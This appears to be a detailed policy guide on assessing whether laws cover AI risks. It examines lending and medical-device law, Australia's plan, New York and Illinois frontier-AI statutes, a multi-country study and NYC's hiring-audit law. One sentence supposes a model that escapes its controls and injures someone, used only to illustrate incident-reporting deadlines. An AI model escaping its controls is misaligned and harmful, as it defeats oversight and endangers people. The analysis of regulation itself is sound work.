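One useful duty still in force requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons. The CFPB said in a 2023 circular that lenders using AI couldn't just tick a reason on its sample form that didn't fit (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence*, 2023). The CFPB has since archived its page for the circular, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), so citing the regulation itself is safer.

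### Health care

Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software intended to diagnose or treat disease is generally a medical device, whether or not it uses AI. The statute excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions, which the regulator explains in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
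- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Small changes in a product can move it across this line. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood tests. It does actively oversee a tool that predicts an event in the next 24 hours, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check the tool's reasoning. Software that makes recommendations to patients instead of professionals also counts as a device.

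The heart-risk tool is hard to score. Software that gives a single recommendation normally fails the third condition, so the device requirements apply to it. But the FDA has announced that it won't enforce those requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met, even though they remain binding and enforceable on paper. Recording the levels separately shows this difference, which matters because the FDA could change its policy without a change in the statute.

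The law firm Frier Levitt notes that the guidance doesn't directly address medical chatbots or assistants that write clinical notes. Some of these may still be medical devices, depending on their intended use, but their developers have to determine that from the statute and other guidance.

The objection therefore holds in both sectors. Medical-device law covers some AI products thoroughly. Older lending law also provides real coverage, but it has a large gap because it no longer covers unintended discrimination.

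### Adding general law without reading the whole statute book

Nobody can check every statute for every risk, so the search for relevant laws has to start from a harm. For example, a lender's model might refuse car loans to Black applicants more often than to white applicants with similar finances.

1. Write the harm in one sentence, naming who suffers it, who causes it and what happens.
2. List the claims a victim could bring and the regulators that could act. Practitioners' handbooks have often done this already. NCLC publishes one that summarises credit-discrimination statutes in every state except Mississippi, which has none, and includes seven from California alone.
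3. For each rule, record whom it reaches, what someone has to prove, and whether it applies before or after the harm.
4. Stop when another handbook or a local lawyer adds nothing new, and keep a record of the search so that any remaining blank is a confirmed absence.

The search for laws that cover the car loan should turn up the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs the use of credit reports. Its notice duty is broader than Regulation B's. According to a footnote to the 2023 circular, reprinted in the Federal Register (2024), the duty applies to "any person" who acts on such a report, including employers and landlords.

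| Rule | Whom it reaches | What someone must prove | When it helps the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act: discrimination | Creditors | Intentional discrimination, under the amended Regulation B | After a refusal |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act: reasons | Creditors | The reasons were missing or inaccurate | After a refusal |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act: notice | Anyone who acts on a credit report | The required notice was missing or incomplete | After a refusal |
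| State fair-lending law | Depends on the state | In some states, an unjustified effect on a protected group | After a refusal |
| Fair Housing Act | Lenders on homes, so not this one | An unjustified effect on a protected group | Doesn't apply |
| Model-risk guidance | Mainly large banks | Not enforceable by itself | Before and during use |

A simple "covered" would hide the pattern in the last column. The binding rules may lead a careful lender to test its model in advance, but an applicant can use them only after a refusal. The one document that recommends testing beforehand isn't enforceable. Most of these rules probably don't apply to a company that only sold the model to the lender.

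Proof is also harder than it appears from the table. A rejected applicant sees only their own decision, but showing an effect on a group requires data about thousands of other applicants, and the lender holds that data.

Rules that apply only after harm has occurred are good enough for some harms but not others. Money can make up for much of the damage from a refused car loan, but not for a death after a missed diagnosis. That is a good reason for medical-device law to require many products to pass a review before sale.

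### The Australian dispute

Australia relies on general law as a matter of national policy. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. The plan's central claim is that existing frameworks "can apply to AI and other emerging technologies" (quoted in Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026, *Australia’s official plan for AI safety*).

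There is a reasonable case for starting with existing law. Webb (2024), in *Australia's AI regulatory landscape*, published by a commercial law firm a year before the plan, points out that the Australian Consumer Law applies across the economy and has worked for apps and social media because it consists of broad principles. Webb wants lawmakers to weigh its flexibility against evidence of harms that existing law can't address, and warns that overlapping rules and regulators could limit AI's benefits. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor quoted in IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, welcomes the approach of looking for gaps first because the uses of AI are so varied.

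Legal researchers Bello y Villarino and Fraser object that AI systems are complex and partly autonomous, which makes it hard to say who is responsible when one causes harm. There have been almost no test cases in negligence, discrimination, consumer or administrative law. Regulators would also need money, and more coordination than the two researchers say they have seen so far. The plan sets up an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million, but IDM reports that the institute can only advise and has no statutory powers. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist, compares the policy to regulating drones with road rules, because AI agents carry out tasks as well as producing text.

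The government and its critics are partly arguing about different levels of coverage. The government's claim that existing law "can apply" concerns the third level, whether the law binds anyone. Attribution mostly affects the fourth, whether someone can enforce the law, and regulators' resources affect the fifth. The government could therefore be right about the third level while its critics are right about the fourth and fifth.

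The attribution problem is also harder under some laws than others. Australia's ban on misleading conduct in business doesn't require proof of intent, so a shop whose chatbot invents a refund policy gains little by blaming the model. Someone suing for negligence has to show that a person or company was careless and that this caused the harm, which is much harder if nobody can explain the model's output. The critics therefore have a stronger case on negligence than on consumer law.

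The shortage of test cases is harder to interpret. It could mean that victims can't identify anyone to sue, that they settle out of court, or that few people have suffered a harm worth suing over. The shortage leaves the plan's claim largely untested.

### Four kinds of overlap

Adding general law fills some blanks and also creates overlaps. Some are harmless or even useful, so a count of overlapping laws tells an assessor very little. Suppose an invented Voice Act requires cloning services to record each speaker's consent and keep the recording for five years. Other laws could overlap with it in four ways:

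| Kind of overlap | The other law | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate duties | A consumer law also requires services to record and keep consent | One file proves compliance with both |
| Complementary duties | A media law requires services to label cloned audio | A service can have perfect consent files and still break the labelling rule |
| Conflicting duties | A privacy law requires services to delete voice recordings after 30 days | Obeying one law means breaking the other |
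| Several regulators with no lead | The Consumer Office and the telecoms regulator can both punish missing consent | The duty is clear, but no rule or agreement settles who acts |

To tell whether two provisions duplicate or conflict with each other, an assessor can compare the duty-bearer, the trigger, the required act and the evidence of compliance. Comparing the evidence is often the quickest test. If inspectors enforcing either provision would accept the same file, the duties are duplicates. Before reporting a conflict, the assessor has to look for exceptions. For example, a privacy law that limits how long data can be stored might allow longer storage where another statute requires it.

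Comparing the duties in overlapping laws won't reveal a missing lead regulator, because the duties may be identical. The assessor has to read the enforcement clauses and any agreements between the agencies. Australia's plan risks leaving AI without a lead regulator, because it spreads responsibility across existing agencies and gives the new institute no power to direct them.

### A worked example from the EU

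*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* includes the example of software that sorts hospital scans so that radiologists see urgent cases first. The EU regulates this software as a medical device, and the AI Act also classes it as high-risk because it is a regulated product with AI built in. The amendments agreed in May 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties for such products to 2 August 2028, so most of this overlap has not yet taken effect.

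| Matter | Medical-device law | AI Act | Kind of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The manufacturer must reduce risks to patients and users | The provider, normally the same company, must reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Duplicate for safety, complementary for other rights |
| Training data | No detailed rule | The provider must use relevant, representative data and check it for bias | Complementary |
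| Human oversight | The manufacturer must design for safe use and supply instructions | The provider must make oversight possible, and the hospital must assign competent people to it | Complementary, with a new duty-bearer |
| Serious incidents | The manufacturer must report deaths and serious harm to health | The provider must report breaches of fundamental-rights law | Complementary |

The last row is easy to get wrong. For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act limits the incident-reporting duty to breaches of fundamental-rights law, presumably because device law already covers injuries. Reporting a patient's death under device law therefore wouldn't fulfil the AI Act duty if the software had also discriminated against patients. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, by contrast, presents incident reporting as a single activity that serves several frameworks at once.

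The duplication costs less than the table might suggest, because the Act lets the manufacturer keep one set of technical documentation for both laws.

The company may need data on patients' ethnicity to check whether the software works equally well for different ethnic groups. EU data-protection law generally forbids it to use such data, but the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to do so to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. This exception largely removes the conflict between checking for bias and complying with data-protection law, so a comparison of only the two main rules would overstate the conflict.

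### What crosswalks can show

Published crosswalks make this kind of comparison across whole frameworks. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* sorts the contents of the AI Act, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 into eight areas, such as data quality, human oversight and monitoring after release. It finds counterparts in all three for each area. This helps a company that wants to keep one set of records instead of three. At the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants hoped such maps would show firms that complying with one framework largely satisfies the others.

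A match shows an assessor of law only that the instruments deal with the same subject. The row on risk assessment, for example, groups three quite different instruments. Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk-management system for a particular high-risk AI system. Under the ISO standard, an organisation assesses risks across its own operations, and an outside body can certify that it does. NIST's framework describes activities that an organisation may choose to carry out, and nobody certifies them.

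An ISO certificate doesn't show that a product complies with the AI Act or create a legal presumption that it does. Products will get that presumption if they meet the harmonised standards that the EU plans to adopt under Article 40 of the Act.

The same system can also receive different risk ratings under different instruments. Credit scoring is high-risk under the AI Act because the Act lists it as such, whereas a lender using NIST's method might measure the risk of its own model and find it modest. The paper sensibly recommends recording both ratings, since averaging them would hide the legal duty that comes with the high-risk one.

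Another law can change a voluntary framework's legal effect. Colorado's original AI Act let companies use NIST's framework or the ISO standard as part of a defence. Colorado replaced that act in 2026, so a crosswalk that still relied on that defence would now be wrong, though neither framework had changed. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* is also one practitioner's reading of the documents, and acknowledges that no field study has tested its scheme.

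### Overlap as a backstop

Some participants in Tanner and colleagues' meeting argued that when laws overlap, organisations spend effort reconciling similar duties instead of improving their practices, and that this affects small organisations and public bodies most. When several regulators are responsible for the same problem, each may also wait for another to act.

But a legislature might want some overlap, as fair lending shows. In 2025, having two federal effects tests for mortgages might have seemed like unnecessary duplication. When the CFPB removed its test, though, mortgage applicants could still bring claims based on discriminatory effects under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court had recognised such claims under that law in 2015. People refused car loans had no equivalent federal claim, so their protection now depends much more on where they live.

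A backstop is most useful if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the rule it backs up. In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed repealing its own regulation on discriminatory effects. NCLC traces the government-wide retreat from the concept to a 2025 executive order that directed agencies to stop using it. The two federal protections are therefore less independent than they look, although the Supreme Court's decision still stands. A state statute that victims can use in state courts is a more reliable backstop, unless federal law overrides it.

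An assessor can test how much a risk's coverage depends on a single rule, agency or policy by removing the strongest rule and scoring the risk again, then removing every rule that depends on the same agency or policy. If the score drops sharply, the risk was covered but the coverage was fragile, and the report should name the rule it depended on.

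## Whether a provision can be enforced as written

A backstop is useful only if somebody can enforce it. Enforceability is the fourth of the six levels of coverage, and an assessor can test it by asking eight questions about each provision.

New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act are good new statutes to practise on because they share most of their wording, which makes the differences easy to see. Both regulate developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The final New York text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois text is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Most of the foreign examples in the table come from the laws that Schwab and colleagues collected.

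### Eight questions for a provision

| Question | A provision that passes | A provision that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty? | New York: a frontier developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework | Singapore's generative AI framework proposes baseline safety tests, but no developer has to run them |
| What triggers it? | Illinois: the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that a defined kind of incident has occurred | Singapore: incidents above a "materiality" threshold, which nobody has set |
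| Can someone check whether the duty-bearer met the standard? | New York: publish any material change to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | United Arab Emirates ethics principles: AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people, with no threshold for either |
| Does someone have to produce evidence? | Illinois: an independent audit every year | New York: large developers must follow their own frameworks, but no outsider has to check |
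| Does an authority have the power to act? | EU: the AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its sale | UK: the AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit, and has no statutory powers |
| Is there a sanction or remedy? | New York: up to $1 million if a large developer fails to report an incident | New York: smaller frontier developers have the same reporting duty, but the Act sets no penalty for breaking it |
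| When does it start? | New York: 1 January 2027 | Kenya's AI strategy promises a channel for reporting incidents, which the government has yet to set up |
| Is it legally valid? | The EU AI Act's duties on model providers: the period for challenging the Act directly in the EU's courts ended in 2024 | California's ban on deceptive election deepfakes: a federal judge struck it down in 2025 |

Recording the eight answers separately is better than adding them up, because a single failure can be enough to prevent enforcement. For example, a provision with a large penalty could score seven out of eight but bind nobody because it doesn't say who must comply.

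The wording that sets when a deadline starts needs especially close reading. Suppose a developer's engineers learn on a Monday that their model has escaped its controls and injured someone, but the company doesn't formally reach that conclusion until Friday. In Illinois the report is due on Thursday, 72 hours after the developer learned the facts. New York allows 72 hours from learning the facts "or" from determining that an incident has occurred, without specifying which applies, so the company could argue that it has until the following Monday. The drafters presumably meant whichever came first.

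A clear trigger can also be very narrow. In both states, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. If a criminal group copied a frontier model, the developer might not have to tell either state until someone was hurt.

The EU's trigger is broader but less certain. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the European Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as "serious incidents". The guidelines aren't binding, but they matter because the Commission alone enforces these rules.

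The standard in the American laws can be checked partly because each company writes its own. A large developer decides which capabilities would be dangerous, publishes a framework for dealing with them, and faces a penalty if it doesn't follow it. A promise to "consider appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to test every model before release. The company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

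The first version of New York's Act went further and would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). When Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced the whole text and made the Act easier to enforce, but a developer can now comply by following a weak framework.

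### New York and Illinois compared

| Matter | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | Every year, from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency-management agency and the attorney general |
| Main penalty for large developers | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The same |
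| Who can seek it | The attorney general | Only the attorney general |
| Failure to file a disclosure statement | $1,000 a day, imposed by the office after a hearing | $1,000 a day, imposed by the agency after a hearing |
| Lawsuits by private individuals | The Act creates no right to sue | The Act creates no right to sue |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None in the Act | Yes, but the main penalty doesn't cover breaches |

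Illinois imposes a stronger duty to produce evidence than New York does. Dougherty (2026), reporting on the Act's signing in July, calls its yearly audit the first such requirement in the country. New York's legislators also considered audits but dropped them along with whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

The Illinois auditor can see unredacted documents, can't have a financial interest in the developer, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. But the audit tests only whether the developer followed the section on frameworks and transparency reports, so a developer could pass even if its model is dangerous. The state receives a redacted copy of the audit report, and the Act doesn't require the developer to hand over the full one.

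New York's office can make rules to implement the Act, a power the Illinois agency lacks, and can consider requiring more reports from developers. New York could therefore fill some of the gaps in its law without new legislation.

The penalties in New York's RAISE Act are small relative to the revenue of the large developers it covers. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as "large", would pay at most $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2% of that revenue. The maximum for a later violation is $3 million, which is 0.015% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion. Under the EU AI Act, the same developer could be fined up to $600 million, because fines on providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's limits were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later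 ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

But these limits apply per violation, and the main penalty clauses don't specify how to count violations. If a developer publishes no framework for a year, that might be one violation or many. The daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement avoids this problem, but at $1,000 a day it would take almost three years to reach $1 million.

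Both Acts also impose duties that their penalties don't cover. In each state, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to publish a basic report on each new model and report incidents within 72 hours, but the main penalty clause covers only large developers. Illinois forbids developers to retaliate against staff who report dangers, but doesn't list retaliation among the breaches that lead to a penalty.

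An assessor has to check general law before calling such duties unenforceable. New York's attorney general can sue businesses over repeated illegal acts, and that power might extend to a small developer that keeps ignoring its duties. In Illinois, an employee may have a claim under the state's older Whistleblower Act.

The drafting also leaves some doubt about who has to file a disclosure statement. Both Acts put the duty on a "large frontier developer", but the daily penalty applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither Act defines. A hospital that runs another organization's model could worry that it has to file. A court would probably limit the penalty to the developers who have the duty, but an assessor should record the doubt.

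Under Japan's 2025 AI statute, businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy but face no penalties for refusing, so the statute fails the checklist's question on sanctions. Yet a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". A 2026 guideline also requires testing of generative AI that public bodies buy, so a supplier that refuses can lose the sale. Someone who read only the statute would miss both sources of pressure. The evidence for how well they work is thin, because it rests largely on one interview.

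### Twenty jurisdictions, provision by provision

Schwab and colleagues' study, published in August 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far to separate what AI rules discuss from what they legally require. It covers rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including France, Brazil, South Korea, India and Kenya. Schwab and colleagues left out the United States and China to focus on places that have to govern models built elsewhere.

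They found 101 instruments that either define a class of general-purpose AI or address a risk specific to it. From these they took 382 provisions in four areas, covering the stages from the first assessment of a model's dangers to the reporting of an accident.

| Area | What counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | A duty to assess risks to a whole sector or to society | Fewer than a quarter of the provisions require anyone to send the result to a named authority |
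| Evaluation and verification | A duty on a particular actor to test a model or system, or check claims about it | Only six of 136 provisions are in binding law |
| Prohibitions, monitoring and detection | Bans on a use, capability or outcome, and duties to look for serious incidents | 56% of the 127 bans don't specify how anyone would detect a breach |
| Serious incident reporting | A duty to notify someone after serious harm | Only three of 27 provisions set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it |

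Five researchers each searched a different set of jurisdictions between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They treated a search as complete only when the researcher had examined every type of official source and an outside expert had reviewed the results without identifying another instrument. They recorded a confirmed absence only after a complete search. If they couldn't finish a search, they recorded "coverage uncertain" until further work resolved the uncertainty. They interviewed experts on Canada, Chile and Japan, and experts on the other 17 jurisdictions checked the findings in writing.

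Language models proposed the coding for 471 of the 587 records, and a researcher checked every field against the original text.

Those 587 records include 205 confirmed absences. The study's summary grid has 23 rows (the 20 jurisdictions and three smaller units, such as Dubai) and four columns, and only about 25 of its 92 cells are blank. Most of the 205 absences therefore probably mean that a single instrument lacks rules in an area, though another instrument in the same jurisdiction may have them. The blank cells are a better measure of gaps in a country's law.

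A blank cell means only that there are no rules directed at general-purpose AI, so South Africa's completely blank row does not account for its general law. The method is worth copying, but an assessor should state whether each rule is missing from one instrument or from the jurisdiction's law as a whole.

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil have more than half of those, and ten jurisdictions have none. Strong wording is a poor guide to legal force, since most of the 94 provisions worded as requirements are outside binding law.

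Fifteen of the 20 binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI. A criminal law against AI-generated images of child abuse can work without defining the model that made them. But the missing definition matters when a law is meant to impose a duty on model developers, because a company then can't tell whether it has the duty. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk. South Korea's equivalent duties require 10²⁶ operations and two further conditions, so a model between the two thresholds can have extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea.

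Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the four areas, counting France and Germany, whose provisions come partly from EU law. Only five have more than one in every area: the EU, the UK, Australia, Japan and Brazil. Schwab and colleagues call this "substantive coverage", which is generous because Japan has no binding provisions and none of the UK's 12 binding provisions puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. The figure counts all rules in each area, so an assessor interested in enforcement would need to recount using only the binding ones.

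According to the study's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. But its detailed results count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the company that built the model. These statements conflict unless "duty" means something different in each. The summary should therefore say only that the study found such a duty in the EU and possibly in South Korea. Elsewhere, most evaluation provisions let companies or agencies assess themselves, and very few define what counts as failing.

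Schwab and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce an incident-reporting duty unless it has someone to receive the report, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. Only two EU provisions and one Brazilian rule for courts set both a deadline and a consequence. The EU's separate reporting duty for the most capable models is backed by fines but requires reports only "without undue delay".

A company can miss a deadline even if the law gives it no fixed length. EU data-protection law requires companies that process data for others to report breaches to their clients "without undue delay", and a company that stayed silent for a year would clearly violate that requirement. Treating such wording as no deadline at all is therefore too strict. An open deadline makes short delays hard to punish, but that is a smaller weakness than having no deadline.

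The figures on bans need a similar adjustment. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 don't specify how to detect a breach. Many of them are in criminal law, though, where the police investigate without a special clause in each offence. This omission is more worrying in an ethics charter, which no police force enforces.

The study's most important limit is that its framework is partly based on one of the laws it rates. The researchers drew the four areas and their thresholds from the EU AI Act and from work by the OECD and the G7, and they acknowledge that this partly explains the EU's strong result. A country that made developers pay for any harm their models caused, for example, might get no credit for it, because liability isn't one of the four areas. To reduce the problem, the researchers lowered the threshold for systemic risk and accepted narrower definitions, such as those of "generative AI".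 These changes help slightly but don't alter the four areas.

The 20 jurisdictions were also chosen deliberately, so the 22% is not a worldwide estimate. The study excludes defence and national security. It also excludes court decisions on what a law means, which can change what a provision requires without changing its text.

### Court challenges and preemption

A provision can pass the first seven questions and still fail in court. California passed two laws on election deepfakes in 2024. One banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content around an election, and the other required large platforms to remove or label such content. Both specified who had to act and let candidates go to court.

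In August 2025, a federal judge struck down both laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The ban on distribution violated the First Amendment, and the rule for platforms conflicted with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A narrower ban might avoid the free-speech problem, but California can't amend section 230.

The ruling doesn't bind courts in Louisiana or Hawaii, which have their own laws on deepfakes, but an assessor can learn from it which arguments to expect there. The record for each provision should therefore include the court, the date, the grounds and whether an appeal is pending.

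A lawsuit can also stop enforcement before a judge decides who is right. Colorado's broad AI act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. In April, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, and the federal government joined the case. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the intervention as apparently the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the president's executive order of December 2025.

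xAI, the federal government and Colorado's own attorney general then asked the court to suspend its deadlines, because the legislature might change the act. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports the result. The judge protected companies from penalties and investigation for anything they did until two weeks after a decision on blocking the law. Colorado soon replaced the act. The new bill dropped mandatory bias audits and moved the start to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). The original audit duty probably never applied to anyone.

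The Justice Department claims that Colorado's act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it required companies to prevent unintentional effects on protected groups. If a court accepted that argument, state fair-lending laws with an effects test could be vulnerable too. Those laws are the fallback protection for people denied a car loan because of a lender's model.

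Congress could override state AI laws more directly through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject, but it has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) recounts that a second attempt at preemption had also failed by April 2026. By then the White House had published a framework for a single federal standard that would replace state rules, and had criticized the Colorado and New York laws in particular.

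The framework doesn't displace state law by itself, though a federal agency could displace it by regulation if Congress had authorised the agency to do so. Illinois passed its frontier AI law after the White House published the framework, and New York has kept its law's start date. As of December 2026, preemption is still a risk to record beside the two states' duties, but not a reason to mark them invalid.

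The two states have prepared for some kinds of federal action. Both let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state has designated one. In Illinois, the standard must also require independent audits. New York's Act also has a severability clause, so the rest of the law survives if a court strikes down one part. An assessor should therefore record validity for each provision. Neither measure would help if Congress removed the states' power to regulate frontier models.

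### The case for vague and soft rules

Some lawyers and officials would object that the checklist favours precise, binding rules, and that these often don't suit a technology that changes so quickly. Tests that a law required in 2024 might now be obsolete. A vague duty or a guideline can still apply as the technology changes, and a legislature can make it stricter once people know what works.

There is good evidence that rules that are voluntary or hard to verify are sometimes strengthened later. According to the RAISE Act's legislative findings, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice voluntarily, and the Act made that practice a duty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on the same approach in bills from several states. In Dubai's international financial centre, the authorities issued conditional bans on some commercial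 uses of AI in 2023, and in 2026 they added a certification scheme to check whether companies meet the conditions. An assessor in 2024 would have been right to mark those bans as hard to verify, but would have had to change the score two years later.

Non-binding rules can also work without becoming law if the body that issues them already has power over those they address. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates published guidance on AI in 2026 that isn't formally binding, but a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. In Chile, a consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI, and an expert told Schwab and colleagues that chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves. But an expert in Canada said that the country's voluntary code carries little weight because major frontier developers haven't signed it.

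India has a different reason for leaving out penalties, which is that the threat of a fine may discourage companies from reporting AI incidents. Its 2025 guidelines propose a national database to which companies could report incidents without fear of punishment. This is sensible if the aim is to learn about accidents, but a law that claims to deter them needs more than penalty-free reporting.

The promised later hardening may not happen, and rules can also soften. New York cut its maximum penalties by 90% and dropped its audits. Brazil's AI bill has been before its legislature for more than three years. The European Commission had the power to make a voluntary code of practice generally valid, which could have extended it to companies that hadn't signed, but lawmakers removed that power in 2026.

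The practice that New York made mandatory was one the largest companies had already adopted. The requirement is useful because it stops them from abandoning the practice and binds competitors that never adopted it. But New York's example gives less reason to expect that measures companies resist, such as limits on which models they may release, will also become mandatory.

An assessor should score the provision as it stands, without giving credit for rules that don't exist yet. A separate note can record who could make the provision stricter, under what power and by when. For New York's reporting duty, the assessor would note that the state's new office can add requirements by regulation. For a guideline from a ministry that has no such power and no licences or contracts to withhold, the assessor would leave the note blank.

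## Whether the duties are carried out

A provision can pass all eight questions about enforceability and still achieve nothing because nobody complies and nobody checks. Auditors face the same problem inside companies, for example when a firm requires two managers to sign every payment above $10,000. An auditor first tests the rule's design by asking whether it would stop a fraudulent payment if everyone followed it. The auditor then tests its operation by picking perhaps 25 large payments from the past year and looking for both signatures. A well-designed rule might still fail in operation because one manager signs blank forms in advance.

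The eight questions test a law's design, but checking whether people carry out its duties requires evidence from outside the text. Asking the responsible people whether they follow the rule is the weakest test. Watching them work or inspecting their records is better, and redoing the work independently and comparing the results is usually best.

The tests an assessor can use depend on who has the duty and how long it has been in effect. New York City has regulated employers' hiring software since 2023, so researchers could check whether employers were complying. US executive orders mostly assign tasks to agencies, so an assessor can check whether each task was done. Many of the main duties in the EU AI Act haven't taken effect, so it makes more sense to check whether anyone is ready to enforce them.

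### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes three duties for an employer that uses one:

- It must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year.
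- It must post a summary of the latest results on its website.
- It must tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses, and let them ask for an alternative process (which it usually doesn't have to grant).

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, or DCWP, has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

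The bias test compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. US employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and still comply with this law, though it might be breaking other laws.

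For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell students look for the audits and notices of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The study doesn't show that the other 95% were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could rent the same software, and only the one that gave its score the most weight would need an audit. A visitor to their websites couldn't tell which employer that was. An employer with no posted audit might also use no such software, might never have heard of the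 law, or might have paid for an audit and kept it private.

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but not those that fail to comply, because nobody knows how many have the duty. Fourteen audits would mean 70% compliance if 20 of the 267 employers used a covered tool, but 10% if 140 did.

The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, not for jobs in New York City. The law had changed what that company did, but its website would look the same as that of a company that ignored the law.

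The published audits are probably not typical either. They contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have good reason not to post a low ratio, since it could help someone sue them for discrimination. An average of the published ratios would therefore mostly reflect the results that employers were comfortable showing.

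The sample consisted mainly of employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later searched for every public audit available as of early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 bias audits. The earlier figure came from a sample of employers and the later one from a search for every audit, so the difference between them isn't evidence of growth since 2023.

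#### Checking the regulator

As the regulator, DCWP has better access than a student with a web browser. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the review in December 2025. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the Comptroller concluded DCWP had not designed or implemented an effective enforcement system.

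The strongest evidence came from the Comptroller's staff, who repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. If all 17 were real and included the one DCWP found, the agency caught about 6% of them. DCWP hadn't used its own formal investigation workbook, nor had it asked the city's technology office for help, although it had an arrangement to do so.

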